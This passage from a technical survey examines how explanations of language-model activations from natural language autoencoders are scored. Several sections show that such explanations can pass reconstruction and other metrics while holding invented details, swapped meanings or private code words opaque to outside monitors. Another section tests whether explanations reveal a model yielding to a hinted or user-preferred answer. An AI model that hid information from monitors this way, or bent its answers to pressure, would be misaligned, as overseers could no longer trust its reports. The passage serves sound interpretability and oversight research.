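Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on five tests with known answers, explanations became more informative as FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% in accuracy on one classification test for the Opus 4.6 NLA. Bazzani and Mossing tracked 12 NLAs of four designs on a wider range of tests through 500 rounds of joint training on Qwen3-8B.

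Scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at naming secret words and at reporting concepts the researchers added to the activations. They got worse at describing how the model solved maths problems and at revealing when a book was written, even though reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information useful to a reader with information more useful for rebuilding the vector. The point of highest FVE may therefore be too late to stop training.

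The same study contains some of the better evidence that NLA explanations are useful. Qwen3-8B judged when a book was written, or a writer's native language, more accurately from NLA descriptions of a few activations than from the text. This held for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The text must contain the clues, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen with the text alone. The NLA therefore made the clues more usable for Qwen. It is less certain that the target had worked out the answer, since during the warm start the verbalizer may have learned to draw such conclusions from Claude's lists. Giving the text to a copy of Qwen trained on the same lists would help settle this.

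Bazzani and Mossing also tried adding an accuracy score to the reward, which a language model assigned after checking each explanation against the text and several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but largely because the explanations became vaguer. For an announcement from Cornell's Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA's explanation named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the explanation from the NLA trained with the accuracy score mentioned only an academic event with a "likely university setting".

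Using the reward only for the last 50 rounds worked better. It substantially increased the accuracy of claims about the text while adding only a little vagueness, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts added to the activations. The reward covers only claims that someone can check against the text. Claims about internal states of the model that the text doesn't reveal have no effect on it, so this training gives no direct reason to trust the claims for which researchers most need an NLA.

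## Telling the true explanation from close false ones

An explanation can be specific enough to identify the activation it came from and still be wrong about what that activation contains. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) reports an example from an early system much like an NLA. Chalnev generated a description of each of 1,000 activations, turned it back into a vector and searched for the closest original, which was the right one 95.7% of the time. But for a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev took the high score mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

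*Identification* means finding the object that a text describes, and *discrimination* means choosing the true account of one object from several similar ones. Someone monitoring a model usually needs discrimination, because they already know which conversation they are examining and want to know whether a particular claim about it is true.

Denamganaï describes both tasks as *referential games*, which are based on the philosopher David Lewis's work on signalling. A speaker sees something and sends a message, and a listener has to act on that message. The listener in NLA training is the reconstructor, which has to rebuild the activation, while the listener in oversight is a person or model that has to pick the true account. NLA training never rewards an explanation for ruling out a false alternative, so Denamganaï predicted that NLA explanations would be good for identification and poor for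 discrimination.

### Building the line-ups

The test used public NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, with 96 chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. Each activation came from a single token near the end of the chatbot's last reply. Denamganaï built the line-ups as follows:

1. A generator, itself a Qwen2.5-7B model, reads the conversation up to that token. It writes one or two sentences about the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user does or what the assistant does.
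2. The same model, acting as a judge, rereads the conversation and rejects accounts that it considers incorrect. It rejected 66 of 400.
3. The generator edits each remaining account into as many as eight rivals by changing one or two claims. A request to fix a Python function might become a request to fix a JavaScript function.
4. Filters remove any rival that reads unnaturally or whose new words occur in the conversation. The judge must also prefer the true account to the rival.

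The judge tended to favour whichever account came first. When it compared two true accounts, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time. Denamganaï therefore kept a rival only if the judge rejected it in both orders. More than half of the line-ups ended up with fewer than eight rivals.

In the identification test, the alternatives are true accounts of other conversations. In another version of the discrimination test, only the true account is paraphrased, so that a reader can't succeed by recognising the generator's original wording.

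Several readers rank the same accounts using different evidence. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, picks one account after reading either the NLA's explanation or the transcript. A much smaller *entailment model*, which estimates whether one text implies another, scores every account from the same material. The NLA's reconstructor turns the explanation and each account into vectors and picks the account closest to the explanation. A linear probe predicts a numerical summary of the conversation from the activation and compares each account with that prediction.

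A reader's score is the share of rival accounts that it ranks below the true one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. If the language model picks a wrong account out of nine, the true account ranks below that one and ties with the other seven rivals, for a score of 0.44.

### Measuring what the evidence adds

A reader who has never seen the conversation may still be able to spot the true account, because editing it to make false ones can leave traces. In one line-up, a reader might guess that "reality-shifting adventure" was the original wording and that "time-traveling" was the edit.

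To measure this, Denamganaï gave each reader the explanation, activation or transcript from a different conversation and left the line-up unchanged. The resulting score is the *shuffled-evidence floor*. As with the normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues used, Denamganaï divides the improvement over this floor by the largest one possible:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

Suppose a reader's average score is 0.70 with the right explanation and 0.60 with one from another conversation, which sets the floor. These scores are invented. A perfect score would be 0.40 above the floor, and the right explanation scores 0.10 above it, so the gain is 25%. If the floor were 0.68, a score of 0.70 would be a gain of only about 6%.

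The floor is an imperfect baseline because a wrong explanation can mislead a reader, which is worse than no explanation. Qwen's reconstructor scored 0.42, below chance, when it compared accounts with another conversation's explanation, so some of its gain with the right explanation may come from no longer being misled. Denamganaï also computed each floor from a single pairing of conversations, and another pairing might give a somewhat different gain.

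### Good identification, poor discrimination

These are the gains for Qwen:

| Reader and evidence | Identification | Discrimination | Discrimination, true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Entailment model, transcript | 55.9% | 62.9% | not tested |
| Language model, explanation | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Entailment model, explanation | 2.6% | 7.4% | 2.6% |
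| Reconstructor, explanation | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Reconstructor, activation | 60.2% | 17.7% | 2.4% |
| Linear probe, activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

Every reader of the explanation or the activation, except the entailment model, had an identification gain of 58% to 74% but a discrimination gain of at most 18%. The reconstructor and the probe lost most of their discrimination gain after the paraphrase, and the rest was indistinguishable from zero, so they had apparently relied on the wording of the true account.

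The language model's 12% gain is real but small. If every line-up had eight rivals, its scores would mean it picked the true account about 32% of the time with the right explanation and 22% with the wrong one, compared with 11% for guessing. On Gemma's explanations its gain was about 25%, with or without the paraphrase. Both gains are far below the 92% to 100% that the same model gained from the transcript.

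An activation oracle did not do much better. Denamganaï gave Gemma's oracle the same activation and the request "Describe this text.", then used the oracle's answer in place of the NLA's explanation. The language model's discrimination gain was 19%, or 8% when the oracle received an activation from the layer its developers use by default. These results may underestimate activation oracles, because they are trained on specific questions and this one never saw the accounts it was supposed to help distinguish. The *logit lens*, which lists the words an activation would make most likely if the model stopped computing there, gave gains of 2% for Qwen and 7% for Gemma.

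The near-perfect scores with the transcript are partly due to the filters, since another model reading the same transcript had already rejected every rival. But the small entailment model was not used in the filtering, and it still gained 63% from the transcript. The differences between the accounts must therefore be fairly plain in the conversation.

Denamganaï also checked that the language model was using its evidence. When a made-up word appeared in both the explanation and the true account, the model scored 0.976. A low gain therefore means that the explanation contains little that helps with the choice, but not necessarily that it is false. If the true account mentions Python and the explanation never names a programming language, the explanation can't help, even if it is entirely true.

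Some evidence suggests that omission is part of the problem. In the first conversations that Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described what the conversation was about, while the NLA described the format and plan of the reply. In a larger comparison for Gemma, 84% of the ideas in the NLA's explanations had no support in the oracle's answers about the same activations. Most readers of Qwen's explanations and activations also had significant gains only on the kind of exchange and the assistant's actions, not on the topic or the user's actions. Checking each claim in the explanations against the transcript would show how much of the failure comes from omissions rather than errors.

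Denamganaï suggests why the reconstructor, at least, discriminates poorly. Two accounts that differ in one claim are almost the same text, so a reconstructor is likely to turn them into almost the same vector, whichever is true. Accounts of different conversations differ in many places and produce vectors that are far apart. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't directly explain why the language model also gained so little.

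The results come from two models with one NLA each, fewer than 100 conversations per model, and one explanation per activation. With so few conversations, the 12% gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 19%. One small model wrote all the accounts and rivals, and its rivals may be easier or harder to reject than the false claims NLAs make. The score also compares accounts only within a conversation. A monitor who has to accept or reject a single account needs one standard for all conversations, and the study did not test one.

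### Why reconstruction cannot certify meaning

Denamganaï also proves that a good reconstruction score can never guarantee good discrimination. Let V be a verbalizer, R its reconstructor and h an activation. The reconstruction is R(V(h)). Now choose a relabelling σ that replaces every possible text with another, without ever giving two texts the same replacement. For example, σ could exchange the words "Python" and "JavaScript" wherever they occur. Apply σ to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading:

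R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Each activation still produces the same output vector, so every reconstruction score, including FVE, stays the same. But someone reading the new explanations will think a conversation about Python is about JavaScript and choose the false account. The 32 descriptions that all moved to the wrong unit were a relabelling of this kind.

A reader who reads relabelled text in the ordinary way gets the same score as one who reads the original text with a relabelled dictionary. Discrimination therefore depends on whether the reader and the verbalizer use words the same way, which reconstruction does not measure. In the extreme case of a random relabelling, the explanation has nothing to do with the line-up, and the reader's expected score falls to that of someone reading an unrelated text.

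These results show what is possible, not what training usually produces. NLA training starts from ordinary English and penalises large departures from the initial writing style, which makes an exact swap of "Python" and "JavaScript" unlikely. Among the NLAs that researchers train in practice, those that reconstruct better could still tend to discriminate better.

The NLA whose warm start used false statements shows that this tendency can fail in practice. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that its FVE after the warm start was only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary NLA. Although this NLA was not a relabelled version of the ordinary one, joint training closed almost the whole gap. Nearly all its claims were still implausible after that training.

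### Identifying a state and explaining what it does

Šekrst and Geld also argue that reconstruction rewards identification, but they contrast identification with describing what an activation does, not with discrimination. Their paper is philosophical and reports no experiments. In one of its examples, an explanation states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim helps to identify the activation, while the second describes what it does. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only as far as the new wording changed the reconstructed vector. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a witness whose description lets the police pick out a suspect but leaves open what the suspect did.

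Šekrst and Geld agree with Denamganaï that reconstruction cannot certify an explanation, but they set a more demanding standard for a good one. Suppose an NLA correctly reports that a user wants help with Python and not JavaScript. This would count as successful discrimination in Denamganaï's line-ups. For Šekrst and Geld, the report only identifies the activation, and an NLA with a perfect discrimination score could fail their test completely if its reports don't describe how activations affect the model's answers.

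Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation altered both the reconstruction and the model's rhyme, so one could object that words about the model's plans do seem to matter. Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word only led the reconstructor to a different activation. The evidence about what that activation does came from adding the resulting vector to the model and observing its output. They recommend listing identifying claims and claims about function separately, and treating the latter as hypotheses until someone tests them by intervention. Many sentences contain both kinds of claim, so separating them would take some judgement.

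### Testing whether a hint caused an answer

Denamganaï's line-ups concern facts that anyone can get from the transcript. An NLA would be more useful if it could reveal something the transcript doesn't show, such as why the model gave an answer. Denamganaï tested one question of this kind, using multiple-choice problems that the models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning.

Suppose the model answers B to a question by itself, but answers D when the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is D. The hint caused the change. In the control version, the professor's opinion is B, and the model keeps its original answer. In both transcripts, the model chooses the letter named in the hint. Only the run without a hint distinguishes the two cases, and no reader sees it. Each reader has to choose between an account in which the hint changed the answer and one in which it made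 no difference.

Readers could do well on this test by checking whether each hint was correct, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints usually pointed to the right one. Someone who knew the correct answers could score 0.82 this way on the MMLU exam questions without any information about the model. Denamganaï therefore also scored subsets in which every hint was wrong, weighting both types of prompt equally so that this method scored 0.5.

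No reader of the NLA's explanation gained more than 8% for either model, with or without the shortcut. The reconstructor also gained no more than 8% when it compared the accounts with the activation itself. At the token just before the answer, none of the explanations for either model mentioned a hint, but a linear probe trained on the same activations could distinguish the two types of prompt. On MMLU, the probe's AUC was 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. On MMLU questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, where knowing the correct answers doesn't help, its AUC was 0.84.

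The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact question, and Denamganaï chose the token position, out of nine, where it did best. It may have detected only that the hint disagreed with the model's own preference. In this dataset, disagreement always meant that the model changed its answer, because Denamganaï left out cases in which the model resisted the hint. Including those cases would test whether the probe detects when a hint has changed the model's answer.

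The choice of token also matters for the NLA. At the last token of the hint, its explanations did repeat the hint's content, but for both types of prompt. They can therefore show that a hint is present, but not whether it changed the answer.

Sood (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, found the same pattern with survey questions and different forms of pressure, such as telling the model that most people had chosen option C. On the main dataset, a simple classifier using the words of the NLA's explanations predicted the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.98 and the direction of the pressure, where Sood could measure it, with an AUC of at least 0.81. Its AUC for predicting whether the pressure had changed the answer was only 0.58 to 0.60, where chance is 0.5. Probes on the same activations scored 0.06 to 0.28 higher.

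Sood then added a sentence to each explanation stating either that the user's opinion had swayed the model or that it had not. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one. Sood hypothesizes that the verbalizer doesn't report the effect of pressure because training never rewarded it for that. The experiment supports this, but the reconstructor may also have ignored the sentences because they were unlike the explanations it had trained on.

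A language model that searches explanations for signs of influence can miss them. Sood planted a word in every explanation from runs where the pressure had worked, and in no others, but the judge model failed to use it. Denamganaï's judge did use a planted word, but that word also appeared in the true account, so the judge only had to match the two. A judge's failure to find signs of influence in an explanation is therefore weaker evidence when the judge has no accounts to compare it with.

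Activation oracles have had similar trouble when researchers ask them directly about influence. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that an oracle could not reliably tell whether a model had changed its answer to suit a user's preference when the model's reasoning justified the new answer without mentioning the user. However, the oracle showed some ability to choose among several plausible reasons why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning. Showing an oracle the rival explanations might therefore improve on the 19% gain, but Denamganaï did not test this.

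Probes can also check the claims in an explanation directly. Dingeto used a probe to rank the words that a verbalizer reported for Pythia-160M, and it ranked true words above false ones with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC rose to 0.96 for the version of Pythia that Dingeto had trained further. However, someone has to choose in advance which facts the probe will test, and researchers often use verbalizers because they don't yet know which facts to look for.

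## Explanations that score well without being grounded

A researcher without a probe for a particular claim has to rely on a score for the explanation, and each score described so far can be high for an explanation that is ungrounded or misleading. But an explanation that does well on one measure may do badly on another, so it helps to compare the measures on the same kinds of explanation. Six kinds have come up repeatedly:

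- a constant, vague text, such as "This unit responds to text"
- a restatement of the input, such as a verbalizer's copy of the words around an activation
- a text that leaks the answer, such as "This applicant should be turned down"
- a correct theme with invented details, such as an explanation that rightly mentions a model's secret word "moon" and adds a lunar expedition that appears nowhere
- descriptions consistently swapped between objects, like the 32 that all moved to the wrong unit
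- a private code that only a co-trained reader can decode

The table shows whether each kind of explanation can score well on a careful version of each measure. For the likelihood gap, the scorer has the input text in both passes, and the control swaps the object but keeps the text the same. For description length, simulation and line-ups, the reader is an outsider who takes words in their ordinary sense and doesn't learn from examples.

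| Kind of explanation | Likelihood gap | Swapped-object control | Two-part description length | Simulation score | Reconstruction | Line-up of close rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and vague | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Restates the input | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaks the answer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Correct theme, invented details | Yes | Yes | With enough data | Yes | Yes | No |
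| Swapped descriptions | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Private code | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

### Vague texts and restatements

A constant text is equally likely for every object, so its gap is zero, and it stays the same when the control swaps the object. In a two-part code, sending the text uses bits without saving any. A reader who has only this text predicts the same activity at every token, which cannot correlate with the true activations, although the text would get a perfect score on a test that measures only recall. A reconstructor can do no better than output the mean activation, which gives an FVE of zero. In a line-up, every conversation has the same explanation, so the reader's score equals the shuffled-evidence floor and the gain is zero.

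A test that checked only whether an explanation was true would not detect that it was ungrounded. Denamganaï points out that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so a game that rewards any true account can be won with an uninformative one. Less vague explanations can still get partial credit. In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a neuron responds to pets, and three pictures in a set of six animal pictures show pets. The explanation "animal" still has an intersection over union of 0.5.

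When the scorer sees the input in both passes, an explanation that only restates the input produces almost no gap between them. Such an explanation also stays the same when the control changes the model but keeps the text. For example, LIT usually answered "Pakistan" for Mohammad Aziz even though the target model had learned "France". A restatement doesn't shorten a two-part code either, because the reader already has the text. In CHIVE, readers who already had the conversation predicted no better when an NLA described it.

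Reconstruction is easier to score well on because the reconstructor doesn't receive the passage. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiment, a few words from the passage were enough for a fairly high score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences from the input, but explanations have fewer than 500 tokens, so many inputs are too long to copy in full. A copy would do best in a line-up, because it gives the reader the transcript itself.

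### Leaks and invented details

The explanation "This applicant should be turned down" only states the decision, but it can have a gap of up to 1 bit if the application leaves both decisions equally likely. The sentence also changes if the control uses a model that made the opposite decision. If the control were matched on the decision, as Mayne and colleagues did when they exchanged explanations between models, the leak would earn no credit. It would also earn none under a two-part code, because the sentence takes more bits to send than the 1 bit it can save. In a simulation test, explanations like this reveal every decision to the reader, much as the class-naming baseline did when the labels were hidden.

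Scoring by reconstruction limits how much a leaked answer can raise the score. If an explanation has only two versions, the reconstructor can produce only two outputs, so the FVE cannot exceed the share of the variance that lies between the approved and rejected cases. That share is probably small for activations from varied texts. In a line-up, naming the answer helps only if the accounts disagree about it, and in Denamganaï's test with hints, both accounts agreed on the letter the model chose.

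Invented details are harder to detect because the score comes from the correct theme. The word "moon" is much more likely with the activation than without it, which raises the score. A made-up expedition that is equally likely either way leaves the total unchanged. The explanation also passes the control, since a copy of the model with the secret word "ship" would get an explanation with a different theme.

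A two-part code counts the length of the invention, but only once. Suppose the invented sentence takes 20 bits, the reader ignores it, and the rest of the explanation saves 0.848 bits per label as before. The explanation then needs about 24 more labels before its total savings exceed its length, and the savings continue to grow after that. A simulation test may not penalise the invention at all if the invented detail rarely comes up, as with the neuron for "2000" and the explanation "2000 and 2001".

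The reconstruction score can also be high when most details don't affect it, as in Dingeto's audit. Line-ups are stricter because all the accounts share the theme, so recognising the theme gives the reader no advantage.

### A code word for each unit

The example with 32 units shows how a private code differs from swapped descriptions. Suppose the explainer writes "zorp" for the unit that responds to French cities, "blick" for the unit that responds to legal terms, and a different made-up word for each of the others. Each word is certain for its own unit and has a probability of 1/32 overall, so

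gap = log₂ 1 − log₂ (1/32) = 5 bits

A reader that trained with the explainer can learn all 32 words and identify the unit every time. An outsider who reads "zorp" still has 32 equally likely units to choose from. The table below compares the code with the correct and swapped descriptions, for an outsider who knows what each unit does. The last column uses the earlier assumption that a reader gives the right label a probability of 0.9 with a correct description, 0.1 with a false one and 0.5 with none.

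| What the explainer writes | Gap | Co-trained reader finds the unit | Outsider finds the unit | Outsider's bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 5 bits | Always | Always | 0.15 |
| Swapped descriptions | 5 bits | Always | Never | 3.32 |
| Code words | 5 bits | Always | 1 time in 32 | 1.00 |

Swapped descriptions and code words both change whenever the unit changes, so they pass the control unless someone knows the right answers. Both also allow perfect reconstruction. Neither shortens a two-part code or helps with simulation for a reader who cannot learn from examples. In a line-up, a code word gives an outsider no help, while a swapped description is worse because it leads them to a false account.

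A reader who can learn from examples could eventually work out the code. Choosing one of 2,048 descriptions for each of the 32 words takes 32 × 11 = 352 bits, and the reader would save that many bits after 416 labels. Description length and simulation scores can therefore detect codes and swaps only if the reader is fixed.

A private code can also use ordinary words, like "paint" in the story about Mia, which may mislead an outsider. In Dingeto's template stories, the co-trained reader scored 0.17 to 0.38 higher on reconstruction than an independent reader after standard training, but only about 0.003 higher when the target model had extra predictors. Another independent reader, trained on differently phrased descriptions, gave nearly the same results.

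### High scores by accident

A high score may not reflect the explanation at all if the answers can be worked out from the test items alone. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) studied fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing sparse autoencoder features. In passages that activate the feature, the software marks the most active tokens, 1.9 on average. In the other passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens for each feature, 3.6 on average.

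One rule answers "no" whenever a passage has that fixed number of marks. It ignores both the explanation and the words of the passage, but its accuracy averaged 96.9% over the two types of passage, compared with 83.8% on the same tests for the language models that had read the explanations. This rule only works if the fixed number is known. Another rule, which only compares the numbers of marks within a test, scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

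The language models may not have used this clue. When Chen gave both types of passage similar marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original readers, hardly changed. Chen also found no proof that such clues had changed the ranking of features. Even so, a score of 84% is less convincing as evidence for an explanation when a rule can reach 97% without using the explanation.

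Chen therefore proposes a condition with two parts. If B is the best score among the rules that ignore the explanation, then

score with the real explanation > B, and score with a shuffled explanation ≤ B

Jev, a commercial model, met this condition on new passages that Chen had cut at random positions. The correlation between its predictions and the true activations averaged 0.331 with the real explanation and 0.013 with one from another feature. The best position-based rules scored close to zero. This condition rules out constant texts and clues in the test items, but leaked answers can still satisfy it, because shuffling the explanations gives the reader the wrong answers.

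### Choosing the best-scoring explanation

Researchers often generate several explanations and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose ten explanations of a neuron are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the winner scores, on average, about 0.15 above the average candidate. This expected lead rises to 0.25 with 100 candidates and 0.32 with 1,000. If the errors come from the choice of passages, scoring the winner on fresh passages removes the expected lead. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend that researchers never score an explanation on the data they used to write it.

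Fresh passages don't correct errors that come from the reader, such as always interpreting a certain phrase too generously. Suppose these errors also have a standard deviation of 0.1. The combined standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14, and the best of ten now leads by about 0.22. Testing the winner on fresh passages with the same reader leaves a lead of 0.11, and so does testing it on the old passages with an independent reader. Removing the whole lead requires both fresh passages and an independent reader.

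Independent readers can be hard to find. In tests by Poché and colleagues, three readers from different developers gave the same answer about 85% of the time. Some of that agreement comes from easy cases, but the readers may also make similar mistakes. Using independent readers and new cases doesn't help when an explanation leaks the answer, since almost any reader will understand "should be turned down" in any new case.

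If the candidates really differ, the winner should keep part of its lead on new text. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected share equals the intraclass correlation that van der Ben and colleagues measured. A Pythia feature chosen for its high simulation score on one collection of text would therefore keep only about 3% of its lead on another.

Selection can also happen within a single explanation. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that models without special training often wrote longer explanations with more guesses about the cause of a behaviour. This can raise the score when an explanation gets credit for mentioning the right cause. An explanation with ten independent guesses, each with a 10% chance of being right, contains at least one correct guess about 65% of the time.

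Searching for the explanation with the best score doesn't always overfit to the metric. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searched for the word-importance explanation that scored best on two metrics, then tested it on four others. It did well on three, but a random explanation scored best on the fourth. The metrics are all based on the idea that changing important words should change the model's prediction, so success on three of them is weaker evidence than success on a different kind of test would be.

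### Training on the score

Training puts more pressure on a score than selection does, because it can produce explanations that the explainer would never have written otherwise. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found this in two sets of metrics for explanations that highlight important words, obtaining near-optimal scores on both without improving the explanations. These metrics depend on how a model responds to text with some of its words removed. Such text is recognisably different from ordinary text, so a score can rise while every prediction and highlight on ordinary text stays the same.

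The comparison table suggests that a reward for reconstruction might encourage restatements, invented details, swaps and codes. A reward for simulation might encourage leaks, and a reward for line-ups might encourage restatements. Whether this happens also depends on where training starts and what else it penalises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of codes in their NLAs, but they expect enough optimisation to produce them eventually. They also saw writing quality decline steadily during training.

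Researchers already use readers' predictions to train models. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation of its own behaviour by how well an outside reader can use it to predict what the model does. One of its examples is "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". This would be a poor policy, but an accurate statement of it would still help an auditor.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned reader to predict people's decisions and reward the explainer. On texts held out from its training, the reader's average loss was 0.57 with the explanation and 0.67 without it, a gain of about 0.14 bits per decision. This shows that the reader uses the explanations, but it could still become inaccurate once the explainer has trained against it, so the paper also checked the reader in its final experiment with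 people. In this setting the explanation can influence the decision it helps to predict, so good predictions may partly reflect persuasion.

Testing on fresh data is a weak defence against training pressure because the explainer will use the same habits on new inputs. The check has to use something that was not part of the training. Dingeto found that false words differ in how much they lower the reconstruction score, and that the least noticeable ones avoid about 87% of the usual drop. For a Pythia model with extra predictors, a new probe on the activations ranked true words above these false ones with an AUC of 0.95. For the ordinary Pythia model, the AUC was 0.51, which is close to chance, so an independent check helps only if it can detect the relevant fact.

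Intervening on the target model is another independent check on an explanation. Šekrst and Geld return to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the original feature had not represented Texas, the swap would probably not have produced that answer, however convincing the explanation was.

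### Pairs of measures

Two measures make up for each other's weaknesses if no kind of explanation can score well on both. In the table, the likelihood gap and line-ups meet this condition. Restatements do well in line-ups but have no gap once the scorer has the text. Leaks, invented details, swaps and codes can have a gap, but they don't help an outsider choose between close rivals. A swapped-object control can replace the gap when token probabilities are unavailable, because the same kinds of explanation pass it.

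The likelihood gap and reconstruction are a poor combination because both depend on whether the text distinguishes one object from another. Invented details, swaps and codes can therefore pass both. Reconstruction and simulation overlap less, because the outside reader in simulation detects swaps and codes. Their main shared weakness is that invented details can pass both.

The table also lists no weakness shared by simulation and line-ups, but it leaves out correct guesses. An explainer may correctly guess from the text what the model did. Such an explanation can help with simulation, reconstruction and line-ups, and it can shorten a two-part code. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations borrowed from another model were nearly as useful as the model's own. However, a guess has no likelihood gap if the explainer would have been just as likely to write it without the object. A test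 of grounding therefore needs either the likelihood gap or a swapped-object control, as well as an outside reader who can check the meaning.

Even a good pair of tests can fail if different parts of an explanation pass each test. Suppose a verbalizer copies the conversation and adds a code word identifying which of 32 equally likely fine-tuned models produced the activation. The code word gives a gap of 5 bits, and the copied conversation lets a reader pick the true account from a line-up. Both scores are high, but an outsider learns nothing about the model. To prevent this, researchers can test one claim at a time, measuring the gap for that claim alone and using a line-up whose accounts differ only in that claim.
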